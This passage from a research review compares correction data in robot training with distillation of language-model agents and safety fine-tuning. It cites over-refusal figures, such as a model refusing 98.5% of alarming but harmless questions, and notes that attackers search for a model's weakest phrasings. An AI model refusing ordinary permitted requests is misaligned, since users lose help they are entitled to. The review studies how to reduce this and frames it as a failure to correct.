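*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) includes a recipe that is closer to near-failure data. The teacher takes over only in runs that the student failed, and the researchers keep only the continuations that succeed. They train on these together with complete demonstrations, again using the student's steps only as context. Accuracy was 0.2 points lower on a question-answering test and 2.6 points lower on simulated household tasks than when the teacher continued all runs and the same success filter was applied, but chance could explain gaps of this size. The recipe cut the cost of running the teacher by 30% and 42%, respectively.

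This is only weak evidence that near-failure data is harmless, because the demonstrations supplied ordinary behaviour. The takeovers also started at random points in the failed runs, presumably sometimes before anything had gone wrong.

In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do train on the student's own steps. The teacher reads a failed run and replaces only the earliest wrong step, then the student continues from there. If the student eventually succeeds, the whole corrected run becomes training data. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 46.1 on eight reasoning tests, compared with 43.0 for one that copied complete teacher runs.

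The opposite choices make sense because the student's steps differ in quality. In one run that Lauffer and colleagues describe, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and training on those turns would reinforce the failure. In the method of Lyu and colleagues, the teacher has checked the student's steps leading up to the correction, and the run has succeeded. A student's own steps seem safe to copy only after a check like this. Sirius similarly drops a robot's actions just before a takeover.

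### The remedies side by side

*PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of earlier intervention for agents. It uses simulated household tasks in which a program can calculate the shortest way to finish from any point. A pivotal mistake is an action that makes that route longer or the task impossible. Replaying 72 failed runs that contained such a mistake, without correcting it, led to success 8% of the time. Replacing the first mistake with the right action raised this to 59%, and correcting a later one helped much less.

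| Remedy | Robots and cars | Single replies | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of ordinary data | Prevented the collapse in *RECALL* | Generic data left severe over-refusal | Adding complete teacher runs helped |
| Balanced sampling | Equal shares of corrections and autonomous data raised success | Alternating attacks and harmless prompts cut refusals from 84% to 49% | An equal mix beat teacher runs alone |
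| Earlier intervention | Prompt takeovers taught more than late ones | Usually no earlier step to correct | Fixing the first mistake raised success from 8% to 59% |
| Matched ordinary data | Replay had to cover the skills worth keeping | 248 matched samples beat about 22,000 generic ones | No direct test in these studies |
| Closeness to the old model | Preserved old skills but limited learning | Little refusal of general questions, but much of alarming ones | No separate test in these studies |

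Balanced sampling gives scarce corrections more influence in robot training. It has a different purpose for single replies, where the harmless half of the data penalizes a model for refusing everything. In the agent experiment by Lauffer and colleagues, a student trained on 961 corrected runs and 961 complete teacher runs solved 39.0% of tasks, compared with 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete teacher runs.

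Early intervention in agents can still work after the first mistake. When He and colleagues left that mistake in place and forced the right action on the next two turns, 58% of the runs succeeded, almost as many as when they prevented it. An agent can usually walk back out of the wrong simulated room, whereas a car cannot undo hitting a kerb. The replays changed actions during a run without training a model, so they show where help is useful but not what a model would learn from it.

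Their training experiments show that a student model can learn to avoid a mistake without learning what to do instead. They tested a standard method in which a copy of the model with extra information scores the student's replies. It cut the typical probability of the original mistake from 0.999 to less than 0.00001, but the right action still had a probability below 1% at every mistake they examined. Their own method also trains the student on recovery actions for the turns after a mistake.

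The evidence on staying close to the old model comes from another experiment by Xue and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Bai and colleagues did. With generic harmless data, the model refused only 6.7% of the general questions and none of the maths problems, but 98.5% of the hardest alarming questions. Matched data cut refusals of those alarming questions to 57.1%, but the success rate of SorryBench's harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. The penalty may have protected everyday behaviour, but this is uncertain because every version used it and reinforcement learning also differs from copying in other ways.

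### Where the comparison breaks down

DAgger exists mainly to address compounding errors, which have little chance to occur in a single reply. If a whole reply counts as one step, $T$ is 1 in the earlier cloning bound, $T^2\epsilon$, and squaring it makes no difference. Errors can compound again in long conversations and agent tasks, but the agent studies here measure task success and don't show whether corrections make an agent refuse harmless work.

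Language models also face attackers who search for the phrasings a model handles worst, whereas a car's road conditions are not chosen to make it fail. Suppose a model responds safely to 9,999 of 10,000 phrasings of a harmful request. Users who pick phrasings at random would cause one failure in 10,000 attempts, but an attacker who finds the weak phrasing can use it every time and share it. Restoring the natural mix of situations, as importance weighting does for the safety driver's data, would therefore give attacks too little weight. Developers have good reason to train on far more attacks than ordinary users send, provided they protect ordinary behaviour in some other way.

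Refusing is the correct response to every attack, so a model that always refuses makes no errors on refusal data. Driving corrections are more varied. If the driver steers left in half of them and right in the other half, a policy that always steers left gets half of them wrong. Takeover data can make a car brake too often, but it usually includes some examples where repeating the same action would be wrong. Refusal data has no such examples until developers add harmless requests.

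GPT-4o can produce each of those requests in seconds by rewriting a harmful one, and the model can supply its own answers. Robot data takes longer to collect. Even 100 short human corrections took about half an hour in the assembly task that Hoque and colleagues studied. Language-model developers can therefore match their harmless data closely to their harmful data, which robotics teams often can't do at the same scale.

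Deciding what counts as harmless is harder. Dabas and colleagues note that OR-Bench treats a question about illicit trading techniques as harmless, though some people might want a model to refuse it. A program that generates thousands of matched requests also classifies each one, and every harmful request it labels harmless teaches the model to help with something it should refuse.
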